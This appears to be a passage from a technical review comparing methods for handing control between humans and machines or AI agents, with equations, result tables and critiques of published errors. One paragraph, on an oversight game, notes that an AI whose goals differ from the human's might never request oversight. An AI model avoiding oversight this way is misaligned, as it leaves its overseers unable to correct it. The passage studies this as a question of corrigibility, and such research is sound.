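| Motorway driving | Fixed cost plus the square of the acceleration | 0.24 | 2.63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Fixed cost per action | 49.77 | 58.84 |

The investment results average 20 runs, but the driving results average only five and the landing results only six. In another driving test, the car had to stop within a marked stretch of road. LICRA's lead was large when the stretch was a tenth of the lane and shrank as the stretch got longer, which fits the idea that deciding whether to act separately from how to act helps most when action is rarely needed. But a version of LICRA also learned fastest and scored highest in the landing task when Mguni and colleagues set the cost of acting to zero, so some of its advantage comes from an easier learning problem rather than from that cost.

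### A budget instead of a price

LICRA can also work under a cap on the number of actions. Mguni and colleagues add the number of remaining actions, $z$, to the state, where it starts at the cap $n$ and falls by one whenever the agent acts. If $z$ goes below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward. The problem is still an MDP, so the convergence proofs still apply, and the best policy depends on both $s$ and $z$. An agent with one action left can save it for a worse situation later.

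A budget on human steps would suit a designer who wants the person to drive at most three steps in ten, because it would enforce that limit in every episode, which a control cost does not. On the simulated road, tracking the number of human steps left (0 to 3) would raise the number of situations from 3,750 to 15,000. The learner would not have to estimate anything more, because the budget does not affect how the drivers steer or how the road responds. Backward induction would exclude the human once the budget reached zero.

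The machine would then have to drive whatever happened, so a strict limit on human effort could be dangerous if traffic stayed heavy. While the agent is still learning, LICRA's large penalty is also weaker than a ban on exceeding the budget, because the agent discovers the penalty by overspending. In a driving test with limited fuel, LICRA learned to complete the task, while most of the comparison algorithms learned nothing. One comparison algorithm, designed for constraints, matched LICRA in some runs but learned more slowly and less reliably.

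### Defer now or wait one more step

LICRA and lazy-MDPs learn by trial and error, which is unacceptable when the trials are medical treatments. Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), a method by Joshi and colleagues, instead uses existing records of how clinicians treated patients in the place where the machine will be used. The machine's policy is fixed.

At each step, SLTD compares two plans. In one, the expert takes this step. In the other, the machine takes it, which delays any deferral by at least one step. From the next step on, both plans follow the same rule for deferring. SLTD defers in state $s$ at step $t$ if

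$$\Pr\big(V_t^{\text{machine now}}(s)<V_t^{\text{expert now}}(s)-c\big)>\tau,$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward, $c$ is the cost of a deferral and τ is a threshold that the designer sets. The expert takes over for one step at a time, and the program repeats the test at the next step.

The probability in the test reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. SLTD uses the records to infer a distribution over possible models, giving more probability to those that fit the data better. It does this separately for each time step, because a patient's response can change during treatment. It then samples models from these distributions and works backwards from the last step, as in backward induction. For each state, it computes both values under every sampled model and calculates the share of models in which the value of deferring now is higher by more than $c$. The sampled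 models differ more when there are few relevant records.

Suppose that deferring now would change the expected outcome by +1 in four of five sampled models and by −10 in the fifth, and that $c$ is 0.5. The share is 0.8, so SLTD defers at a threshold of 0.5, although the average change is −1.2. If the changes were instead 0 in four models and +20 in the fifth, the share would be only 0.2 and SLTD would leave the machine in control, although deferring would gain 4 on average. The test counts the models in which deferral is better but ignores the size of the difference. A cautious designer can partly correct for this by choosing a low threshold τ, so that SLTD calls the clinician even if only a few models predict a disaster.

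UCRL2-MC treats uncertainty in the opposite way to SLTD, by favouring agents it has little data on. SLTD does not collect new data, so exploring would not improve its estimates.

The printed equations subtract $c$ only for the deferral under consideration, so they understate the total charge for a choice that makes many later deferrals likely. The 2-layer model's full cost function avoids this by adding up all later charges.

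### What SLTD gained on synthetic and medical data

The synthetic task has eight states and 15 steps. State 6 has a reward of −5 and every other state has a reward of 1. The machine chooses badly in states 2, 3 and 4, which makes state 6 more likely later. The better of the two actions changes twice during the episode. SLTD deferred in states 2, 3 and 4, before the harm occurred. A version that used only the immediate reward did not defer until state 6.

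The second task used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which one patient's characteristics gradually change into another's. The two HIV studies used records of 32,960 patients and were about when to switch from one line of drug therapy to another. Higher values in the table are better, and none include the cost of deferring.

| Data | Machine alone | Expert alone | SLTD with one model | SLTD with many models | Steps deferred (many models) |
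|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.01 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.68 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first study | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.31 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second study | 3.29 | 5.63 | 6.49 | 8.75 | 46% |

SLTD did better than the expert while deferring on about half of the steps or fewer, although the difference in the first HIV study was within the margin of error. Sampling many models instead of one made almost no difference in the two simulated tasks but a large difference for HIV. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the amount of uncertainty about the model. In an example from the diabetes simulator, this uncertainty made up only about 1% of the variance in the outcome. The rest was randomness in the patient's response, which more data would not remove. They suggest showing clinicians this breakdown when the program defers, because clinicians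 should react differently to the two kinds of uncertainty.

Planning ahead did not help everywhere. On the diabetes simulator, the version that considered only the immediate reward reached 36.82, practically the same as the full method, because treatment effects appear quickly. The "clinician" in that task was a learned policy with some random actions. The HIV values are estimates from past records, and no patient received treatment under the rule.

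Joshi and colleagues also report that SLTD beat planning in an augmented MDP, with a value of 8.03 against 3.04 on the synthetic task. The version they tested handed over control permanently at the first deferral and had no information about the expert's policy, so this result should not count against the augmented MDP of Balazadeh and colleagues. Backward induction with both policies and the true probabilities would, by definition, find the best rule for the synthetic task.

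### A manager that waits for a violation

All the rules so far make a decision at every step. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, use a learned manager that lets the chosen agent keep control until the team breaks a constraint, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance to other cars. The manager then chooses again and may keep the same agent. Their earlier managers chose an agent at every step.

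The manager sees the state at the start, at each violation and at the end, but nothing in between. To predict where a choice will lead, it needs only the probabilities of the next violation under each agent. Suppose that on every step the human speeds with probability 0.04, gets too close to another car with probability 0.01, and otherwise carries on. The next intervention is then for speeding with probability 0.04/0.05 = 80% and for distance with probability 20%, and it comes after 20 steps on average. In general, let the matrix $\mathbf Q$ hold the probabilities of moving between acceptable states under that agent, and $\mathbf R$ those of moving from an acceptable state to a violation. The probabilities for the next violation are then

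$$B=(I-\mathbf Q)^{-1}\mathbf R=(I+\mathbf Q+\mathbf Q^2+\dots)\,\mathbf R,$$

which adds up the cases in which the agent lasts one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The manager does not compute this matrix but learns from experience which agent to choose.

Its reward for an episode is

$$\mathbf 1\{\text{goal reached}\}-\tanh\Big(\delta\sum_x\rho_x c_x\Big),$$

where $\rho_x$ is the frequency of violations of type $x$, $c_x$ here is the penalty for that type (not the switching cost), and δ sets how strongly penalties count. If the weighted sum is 0.7 and δ is 1, a team that reaches its goal earns 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so a very bad episode cannot dominate the training. It also means that once the sum is large, further violations cost almost nothing.

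Fuchs and colleagues do not penalize human effort or handovers themselves, because a manager may have no way to measure what each agent's work costs. This approach also leaves the agents undisturbed between violations. If violations are 20 steps apart, the manager decides once instead of 20 times.

The main drawback is that the manager cannot act on its predictions until the next violation. In the earlier example of a driver approaching dense traffic, a constraint on the distance to other cars would trigger the late handover instead of the much better early one. The designer could add a constraint that triggers well before the traffic, but would then be doing by hand the planning that an MDP automates.

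A switcher that decides at every step could copy the manager by changing drivers only at violations. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as the manager's, provided it has full knowledge and there is no penalty for deciding. The reasons to use the manager are easier learning and fewer interruptions.

Fuchs and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulation with a "human" driver and an autonomous one. Both could make errors, for instance because bad weather affected what they saw. Other vehicles got in the way, so the drivers had to avoid collisions and control the car's speed. The drivers were already trained, and only the manager learned. Fuchs and colleagues compared the manager with each driver alone and with a manager that chose at random.

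The best result among many teams was about 187% of the best agent's performance alone, an improvement of 87%. It came from teams whose members were about equally good and drove in mixed conditions, where choosing the right agent helps most. When one agent was nearly perfect, the manager learned to rely on it, and the team could do little better than that agent alone. A low baseline also makes the percentage look more impressive. If the best agent alone scored 0.3, for example, 187% of that would be 0.56.

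Fuchs and colleagues considered a direct comparison with other methods impossible because the settings differ too much. A comparison with one of their own earlier managers would have shown how much, if anything, the team loses by waiting for violations.

### Handing over once and for good

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files or running code. Small models are cheap but can get stuck, often by repeating the same action. *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) starts each task with a small model and lets a program pass the task at most once to a larger model, which then finishes it.

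At each step $t$, the program scores several warning signs, such as repeated actions, invalid commands, uncertainty and lack of progress. It takes a weighted average of these scores and adds it to a running total $R(t)$. It then computes

$$q(t)=\pi(x)\,F\big(R(t)\mid x\big),$$

where $x$ describes the task, $\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability that the larger model would solve it from the start, and $F$ is the estimated probability that enough has gone wrong to justify a handover. The program hands over as soon as $q(t)$ reaches a threshold α.

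The factor $\pi(x)$ avoids spending money on tasks the larger model is unlikely to complete. If α is 0.3 and the larger model has a 20% chance of success, the small model keeps the task however badly it is doing. If the chance is 80%, it hands the task over once $F$ reaches 0.375.

Lei and Huang fitted these quantities by running both models separately on every training task. When only the larger model succeeded, a third model used the records to mark when a handover would have been useful and still in time. When both succeeded, the small model's final total gave only a lower bound on the handover point, if there was one. TACIT-Switch borrows its statistics from medical studies, where researchers handle data from patients still alive at the end in the same way. When the larger model failed, the records gave no evidence that a handover would have helped.

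Lei and Huang then used separate tasks to choose the α that gave the most successes within a cost budget. The price therefore affects only the threshold, so a company could adjust α when prices change without refitting the score.

The following results are for models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on 134 new tasks from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. One unit of cost is one call to a model with 4 billion parameters.

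| Rule | Tasks solved | Average cost | Calls to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 12.7% | 102 | 0% |
| Choose a model before the start | 33.6% | 213 | 73% |
| Larger model for single uncertain steps | 31.3% | 168 | 23% |
| Continue or restart after four steps | 35.8% | 206 | 60% |
| TACIT-Switch | 45.5% | 165 | 47% |
| Larger model alone | 50.7% | 231 | 100% |

TACIT-Switch solved more tasks than the other three learned rules and cost slightly less. It solved nearly as many tasks as the larger model alone, at about 70% of the cost. With an even smaller starting model, it solved 48.5% of tasks, but the larger model then made 80% of the calls. On 67 data-analysis tasks, it solved 49, against 46 for the larger model alone and 45 for each of the other learned rules. These differences could easily be due to chance.

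In a separate simulation, Lei and Huang tested which information mattered. At the same cost, a rule that used only the task description succeeded 66.6% of the time, one that used only the warning signs succeeded 71.4% of the time, and the full method succeeded 73.5% of the time. Signs that appeared during a task were therefore more useful than the description available beforehand.

The results do not show that permanent handovers are better than temporary ones. The rule with temporary handovers used only the small model's uncertainty about its current action, while TACIT-Switch added up several signs over the whole task. Lei and Huang acknowledge that a permanent handover can be wasteful when brief help would be enough.

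### What does not carry over to a driver who can hand back

Suppose a machine starts a 100-step drive with 20 steps of dense traffic. Compared with machine driving, human driving would lower the cost by 0.3 per step in the traffic and raise it by 0.2 per step on the 80 clear steps that follow. A permanent handover to the human at the start would save 6 and then lose 16, so under a one-way rule the machine would keep driving. If the human can hand control back after the traffic and each handover adds 1 to the cost, the net saving is 6 − 2 = 4. Two-way switching therefore lets the human take over for problems that are too short to justify a permanent handover.

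The running total would also have to change. It can only rise, which is harmless if control never returns. In a car, a few difficult moments early in the drive would count against the machine for the rest of the journey. A score for two-way handovers would have to fall when the difficulty passes, and returning control would need a separate test.

The training data would also be harder to get. Lei and Huang could give both models the same task from the same starting point, but nobody can send a person and a machine through exactly the same traffic on a real road. A language model can also continue from the record of earlier steps without the seconds of unsteady steering that follow a human takeover, so a score that triggers a switch only when failure is fairly likely may be too late for a driver even if it is early enough for software.

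Adding up evidence before a handover is still a good idea for cars with noisy sensors. Estimating whether the new driver could still recover would also be useful, since a handover seconds before an unavoidable collision doesn't help.

The table sets these rules beside UCRL2-MC, the only one with a bound on the cost of learning.

| Rule | Who decides | When | Charge | Must be known or available | Guarantee |
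|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2-MC | Switching policy | Every step | Outcomes, steps in control, handovers | All costs | Regret of order √T, with high probability |
| Lazy-MDP | Learning agent | Every step | Each step on which it acts | A default policy | Exact planning finds the best policy for the penalty |
| LICRA | Learning agent | Every step | Each action, or a cap on actions | Cost of acting | Q-learning version converges to the best policy |
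| SLTD | Deferral program | Every step | Each deferral | Machine's policy and records of the expert | None on outcomes |
| Delegation manager | Learned manager | At a violation | Violations, by type | Constraints, penalties and trained agents | Converges to the best choices at violations, under standard conditions |
| TACIT-Switch | Handover program | At most once | Model calls, through a budget | Runs of both models and marked handover times | Small error in the score if few marks are wrong |

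## When the human can override, refuse or take back control

When UCRL2-MC gives the human control of a step, the human takes that step. A real driver might ignore the request, respond too late, or take the wheel without being asked. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that software agents' rules for returning control to a person have to allow for uncertainty about whether that person is available.

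Refusal is the easiest of these to model. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) assumes that a person follows the recommended policy with probability θ and otherwise sticks to their usual one. The algorithm looks for the recommendations that work best for that θ, and these may differ from the best decisions. Suppose asking a driver to take over at the last moment, instead of a minute earlier, saves 2 units of human effort, but ignoring the late request carries a penalty of 10. The late request is better if the driver always responds. If the driver ignores three late requests in ten, the average penalty is 3, which is more than the 2 units saved, so it is better to ask early and leave time to ask again. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) lets θ depend on the state and the advice, and allows the machine to withhold advice that isn't worth giving.

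These models cover a person who doesn't do what the machine suggests, but not one who takes control without being asked.

### Transfers that either side can start

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) replaces the central switcher with two agents, the human and the machine, that minimise the same total cost. At each step, each agent either waits or acts. Acting means taking over or requesting a transfer. It costs the human $h$ and the machine $a$ (here $a$ is a cost, not a steering action), even if the same agent stays in control.

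The human has more authority than the machine. While the human is in control, the machine can take over only if both act, so the human can refuse by waiting. While the machine is in control, the human is certain to take over if both act. The human can also override the machine by acting alone. This override succeeds with probability $p$ and might fail because of a slow interface, for example.

Let $V^M$ and $V^H$ be the expected costs from the next step onwards with the machine and the human in control, respectively, and let $g=V^M-V^H$ be how much human control reduces that cost. The table gives the change in expected cost compared with both agents waiting.

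| Human | Machine | If the machine is in control | If the human is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 (machine keeps control) | 0 (human keeps control) |
| Waits | Acts | $a$ (machine keeps control) | $a$ (human keeps control) |
| Acts | Waits | $h-pg$ (human takes over with probability $p$) | $h$ (human keeps control) |
| Acts | Acts | $h+a-g$ (human takes over) | $h+a+g$ (machine takes over) |

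The best joint choice is the row with the lowest value. Banik and Hovakimyan note that when the players share a cost, the game is equivalent to an MDP, so backward induction can solve it.

Control in the model is more centralized than it seems. The human can act without permission, but the solution assumes that they know $g$ and act exactly when the joint plan calls for it. The model doesn't cover a driver who takes over out of panic, or one who disagrees with the plan.

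### When an override is worth trying

Suppose the machine is in control. An override is better than waiting if $h-pg<0$, and better than a joint handover if $h-pg<h+a-g$. The human should therefore override when

$$\frac{h}{p}<g<\frac{a}{1-p}.$$

The lower limit rises as overrides become less reliable, because the human loses $h$ on every attempt, including the failed ones. The upper limit reflects the net benefit of the machine's request, which raises the chance of a transfer from $p$ to 1, for a gain of $(1-p)g$ and a loss of $a$.

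With $h=1$, $a=3$ and $p=0.5$, the limits are 2 and 6:

| Future saving $g$ | Both wait | Human overrides | Both act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | Machine keeps control |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Override |
| 5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | Override |
| 8 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Joint handover |

If the human is in control, handing control to the machine is worthwhile only when $g$ is below −4, because both agents have to act. When $g$ is between −4 and 2, whoever is in control should keep it, as in the example with clear and busy traffic.

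An override can be the best choice only if its lower limit is below its upper limit, which requires

$$p>p^*=\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

Here $p^*$ is 0.25. Below that, any saving large enough to justify an unreliable override also justifies a joint handover, which is certain to work.

### A gap in the published rule

The published rule matches this derivation when $p$ is above $p^*$ but not when it is below. As Banik and Hovakimyan explain the cases, the machine keeps control whenever $g<h/p$. With $h=1$, $a=3$ and $p=0.2$, that means up to $g=5$, but a joint handover already lowers the expected cost when $g$ is above $h+a=4$. At $g=4.5$, compared with waiting, an override adds 0.1 to the expected cost and a joint handover saves 0.5, so the published rule is wrong to leave the machine in control.

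The proof compares an override with waiting and with a joint handover, but it never compares waiting with a joint handover. At $g=4.5$, waiting is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can gain by acting alone, but both would gain by acting together. In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the work, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) warned at this point in the proof that waiting might be an inferior equilibrium, whereas the 2026 proof states that it is optimal. The error is easy to fix by computing the value of every option and taking the lowest.

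### Linear systems with quadratic costs

With many possible states, backward induction has to fill a large table. Banik and Hovakimyan avoid this for linear systems, such as a vehicle whose deviation from its target shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. Let $x$ be the deviation, which becomes $bx$ after a step of human control and $mx$ after a step of machine control. All costs are multiples of $x^2$, including the costs of acting, $Hx^2$ and $Ax^2$. The expected costs-to-go then have the form $P_k^Hx^2$ and $P_k^Mx^2$, and with all the options included, the recursion is

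$$\begin{aligned}
P_k^M&=G^M+\min\{m^2P_{k+1}^M,\;\;p\,b^2P_{k+1}^H+(1-p)m^2P_{k+1}^M+H,\;\;b^2P_{k+1}^H+H+A\},\\
P_k^H&=G^H+\min\{b^2P_{k+1}^H,\;\;m^2P_{k+1}^M+H+A\},
\end{aligned}$$

where $G^M$ and $G^H$ are the costs per step of machine and human control. The factor $x^2$ cancels, so the best choice at each step is the same for every deviation, and two numbers per step replace the table.

This assumes, oddly, that the penalty for taking over is zero when the vehicle is exactly on target and quadruples when its deviation doubles. A distracted driver needs time to look up even when the car is in the middle of its lane, though some handovers are harder in a bad situation.

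In Banik and Hovakimyan's one-dimensional example, the human reduces the deviation by 9% per step and the machine by 6%, but human control costs more per step (1.2 against 1). With $H=0.35$ and $A=0.2$, $p^*$ is about 0.64. They found no overrides below that value. Overrides began at about $p=0.68$, and at $p=0.9$ overriding was the best choice on 32 of 40 steps.

They also report different policies for $p=0.4$ and $p=0.55$, which cannot both be optimal. Both values are below $p^*$, where the best policy never uses an override and so cannot depend on $p$. For both values, the recursion above gives a policy that, when the machine is in control, uses a joint handover during the first 30 steps and no handover during the last ten.

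With more than one dimension, $P^M$ and $P^H$ become matrices, and the best choice can depend on the direction of the deviation. An override may be worthwhile when a car is far from the centre of its lane but not when it is only pointing the wrong way. The minimum of several quadratic functions is generally not quadratic, so a single matrix per controller generally cannot describe the best cost exactly. The recursion is exact only if the same option is best in every direction.

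Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a car keeping to its lane, with two dimensions and $p=0.6$. Their measure of worst-case cost was 270.2 for the machine alone, 222.5 for the human alone and 219.8 for their policy, only about 1% better than the human. Since $p^*$ is two thirds in this test, overrides should have played no part in this result.

### The quadrotor test

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method in their companion paper on a simulated quadrotor drone that must descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. The "human" is a control program that corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the machine is a slower program with a lower cost. Their costs of acting are $0.3$ and $0.2$ times the squared deviation, respectively, so $p^*$ is 0.6. To imitate changes in attention, they set $p$ to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight.

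The results are averages over 1,000 simulated flights with random starting states:

| Rule | Total cost | Handovers | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human alone | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. These figures do not match the 35% and 47% in the paper's conclusion. The text also gives the human's share of control as 59%.

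The rule based on large errors did worse than either controller alone. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that such rules cause unnecessary handovers, but this one caused only half as many as Flip-Team. It more likely did worse because it switched at the wrong times, though the paper does not test this.

The policy also conflicts with the paper's own theorem. As the paper describes it, the human keeps trying to override from the start of the flight, with no request from the machine. But $p$ is 0.3 there, half of $p^*$, so an override can't be the best choice. The 6% gain shows that this policy beat the two simple alternatives in this simulation, but not that it was optimal.

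### Estimating the override probability

The quadrotor test assumes that $p$ is known. For real use, Banik and Hovakimyan propose an estimate from past behaviour: look at all the occasions on which the machine was in control and did not request a transfer, and count the share on which the human chose to override. They make a separate estimate for each step of the task, using repeated runs. A second version updates the estimate during a run:

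$$\hat p_k=\lambda\hat p_{k-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{override at step }k\}.$$

With λ = 0.9 and a current estimate of 0.5, an override raises the estimate to 0.55, and a step without one lowers it to 0.45. If the estimate falls below the critical threshold, the system should not rely on an override and might alert the operator.

The proposed estimate measures how often people try to override, but the cost comparison needs the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that in 100 steps of machine control a driver tries to override ten times and succeeds nine times. The proposed estimate is 0.1, but the success rate is 0.9. With $h=1$ and $a=3$, using 0.1 would imply that the driver should never override alone, whereas using 0.9 would imply that overriding is worthwhile once $g$ exceeds 1.1.

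The quadrotor paper calls $p$ the human's "override propensity", the likelihood that they use their authority, whereas *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempt succeeds. Only the second definition fits the formulas, in which the human has already decided to act and incurred $h$. An estimate based on propensity would also make a driver look unreliable if they rarely intervened because the machine was driving well.

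Counting successes among attempts would fix this and be much easier than learning how a person drives. If $p$ is about 0.5 and does not vary with the situation, 100 attempts would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. But attempts may be rare, and the success rate in calm conditions may be a poor guide to the rate in an emergency.

Nobody has calibrated $p$ on real operators, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave this to future work. Some of the necessary records exist for software. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often users step in while an AI agent operates a website, and how often they hand control back afterwards. To estimate $p$, researchers would also have to record failed attempts to switch control.

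### If the machine has to ask

The ability to override matters most when the human and the machine have different goals. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the AI asks. This setup is close to Flip-Team with $p=0$. If the human and the machine had the same costs, the machine would request a transfer whenever $g$ exceeded $h+a$, and the lack of an override would do limited harm. A machine with different goals might never ask, so safety depends on its willingness to accept oversight, known as corrigibility.

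*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps this restriction and gives each side private information. The AI sees whether the human wanted to oversee a step only if it asks. An AI that never asks therefore can't use the human's choices to learn what the human wants.

In 2025, Banik and Hovakimyan suggested that $p$ falls below 1 because the human and the machine disagree, so they set $p$ to 1 and gave each agent its own costs. To keep the problem manageable, they looked for a potential function, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as an agent's own cost whenever that agent alone changes its choice. With such a function, both agents can act as if they were minimising the same quantity.

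When the human is in control, checking the four combinations of choices shows that an exact potential exists only if both agents assign the same value to $g$, which is how much better it would be for the human to stay in control. They can still disagree about how much effort a transfer takes, but a serious conflict of goals would usually violate this condition.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

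The machine in Flip-Team is as reliable after a mistake as before it. Yan and colleagues drop this assumption for AI agents that work on long projects. In one of their examples, a coding agent tries to read a file from the wrong location and, three minutes later, wrongly reports that a setup step is missing. If the agent builds on such mistakes, a recent error is a reason for the human to take back control even when the project still looks fine.

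They use a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of later events. It has two types of error: false beliefs about the project and invalid actions. For type $i$, the error rate is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\mu_i+(1-e_t)\sum_{\text{past errors}}A_{ij}\,(1+2r)^{-3/2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the baseline rate, $j$ the type of the past error, $r$ the time since it happened, and $e_t$ the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. In the simulation, false beliefs have a baseline rate of 0.35 per unit of time. Right after one occurs under AI control, the rate is about 0.75, and one unit later it is back to 0.43. A run lasts eight units.

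While the human is in control, the policy also sets how carefully to check the work. Full checking stops old errors from causing new ones but does not affect the baseline error rate. Under AI control, checking stays at 0.01.

Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in real coding sessions from five software projects. They fitted error rates to some sessions and tested them on 78 later ones, which contained 52 errors. Including past errors improved the log likelihood of the errors' timing by 10.0, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. The improvement on an earlier, smaller test set was only 1.9, with an interval that included zero, and they call the analysis exploratory. The result also does not show that errors cause other errors, because a difficult task could produce several in a row even if none affected the next. Human checking would then help less than it does in the model.

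### Choosing how urgently to switch

The policy controls the timing of a handover only through a switching rate ν between 0 and 4. At a constant rate, the average wait is 1/ν, so even at the maximum rate a takeover takes a quarter of a time unit on average. Yan and colleagues say this mechanism is unsuitable as an emergency stop, and that critical errors may need an immediate override outside the model.

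Switching has two costs. Each completed handover costs 0.2, as with the switching cost $c_x$. There is also a running cost of $0.15\nu^2$ per unit of time while the policy is trying to switch. Waiting for a handover at a rate of 1 costs 0.15 on average, and at a rate of 4 it costs 0.6, so haste is expensive. If switching would improve the expected future score by $D$, the best rate is

$$\nu^*=\frac{D-0.2}{0.3},$$

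limited to the range from 0 to 4. An improvement of 0.5 gives a rate of 1, and an improvement of 1.4 or more gives the maximum. In Flip-Team, a small change in $g$ can turn waiting into an override, but here the urgency rises gradually.

In the experiments, a learned policy decides for the human when to take back control. The policy is trained with PPO, the learning algorithm also used in the LICRA tests. It observes the time, the quality of the project, who is in control, and every error as soon as it happens. It also observes 40 running totals, 20 for each type of error, which rise by one at each error and then fade at different speeds, so they reflect how recent the errors were. It observes the AI's proposed action only while the AI is in control, and it never observes the true error rates or how far the AI's proposals have drifted from what they should be.

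The assumption that a supervisor notices errors immediately is generous. In the coding records, reviewers identified the errors afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared later in the session. A supervisor who noticed errors late would often take over after several more had happened.

### How close the learner came to full information

Yan and colleagues also computed a benchmark policy with access to all the model's parameters and the hidden error in the AI's proposals. They used neural networks to approximate the solution to the equations for the best policy, so the benchmark is not an exact upper limit. The scores below are averages over 4,096 simulated runs for each starting point. They include all costs and a large penalty for instability, and higher scores are better.

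| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information benchmark | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| PPO with the running totals | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| PPO without them | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |

When the AI started in control, the learned policy achieved about 93% of the benchmark's improvement over leaving the AI in control. When the human started in control, it achieved 75% of the benchmark's improvement over leaving the human in control. PPO without the running totals did worse than the human alone.

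The case for the running totals is weaker than this comparison suggests, because they did not improve two other learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Yan and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so their margins of error cover randomness in the test runs but not in training.

They then retrained the policy with different risks and costs. The table shows the human's share of the time in control.

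| Setting | AI start | Human start |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Past errors matter half as much | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Past errors matter 1.5 times as much | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Human's fixed cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Human's fixed cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Handover fee halved | 45.4% | 58.1% |
| Handover fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

The human's share of control is very sensitive to the cost assigned to human control, which a company might find hard to estimate to within 25%. Doubling the cost of a handover favours whoever starts in control, as in the traffic example.

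When past errors had a stronger effect, total errors fell (from 5.6 to 5.1 per run when the AI started in control) because the human was in control for longer. A low error count in such a system therefore does not show that the AI is safe to leave alone.

Halving the handover fee reduced the average number of handovers from 1.46 to 1.34 when the AI started in control, and from 2.01 to 1.92 when the human did. Lowering the fee can never make an optimal policy switch less on average, so the training was imperfect. Small differences between the settings may therefore come from the training, but the large effects of risk and human cost are much harder to explain that way.

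The simulated human also works at full ability from the moment of takeover. A driver who has just taken the wheel needs time before working at full ability, and so does someone who takes over a coding project and has to find out what the agent has done. If this takes long enough, it may be better to keep the human in control for longer, or to leave a minor error to the AI.
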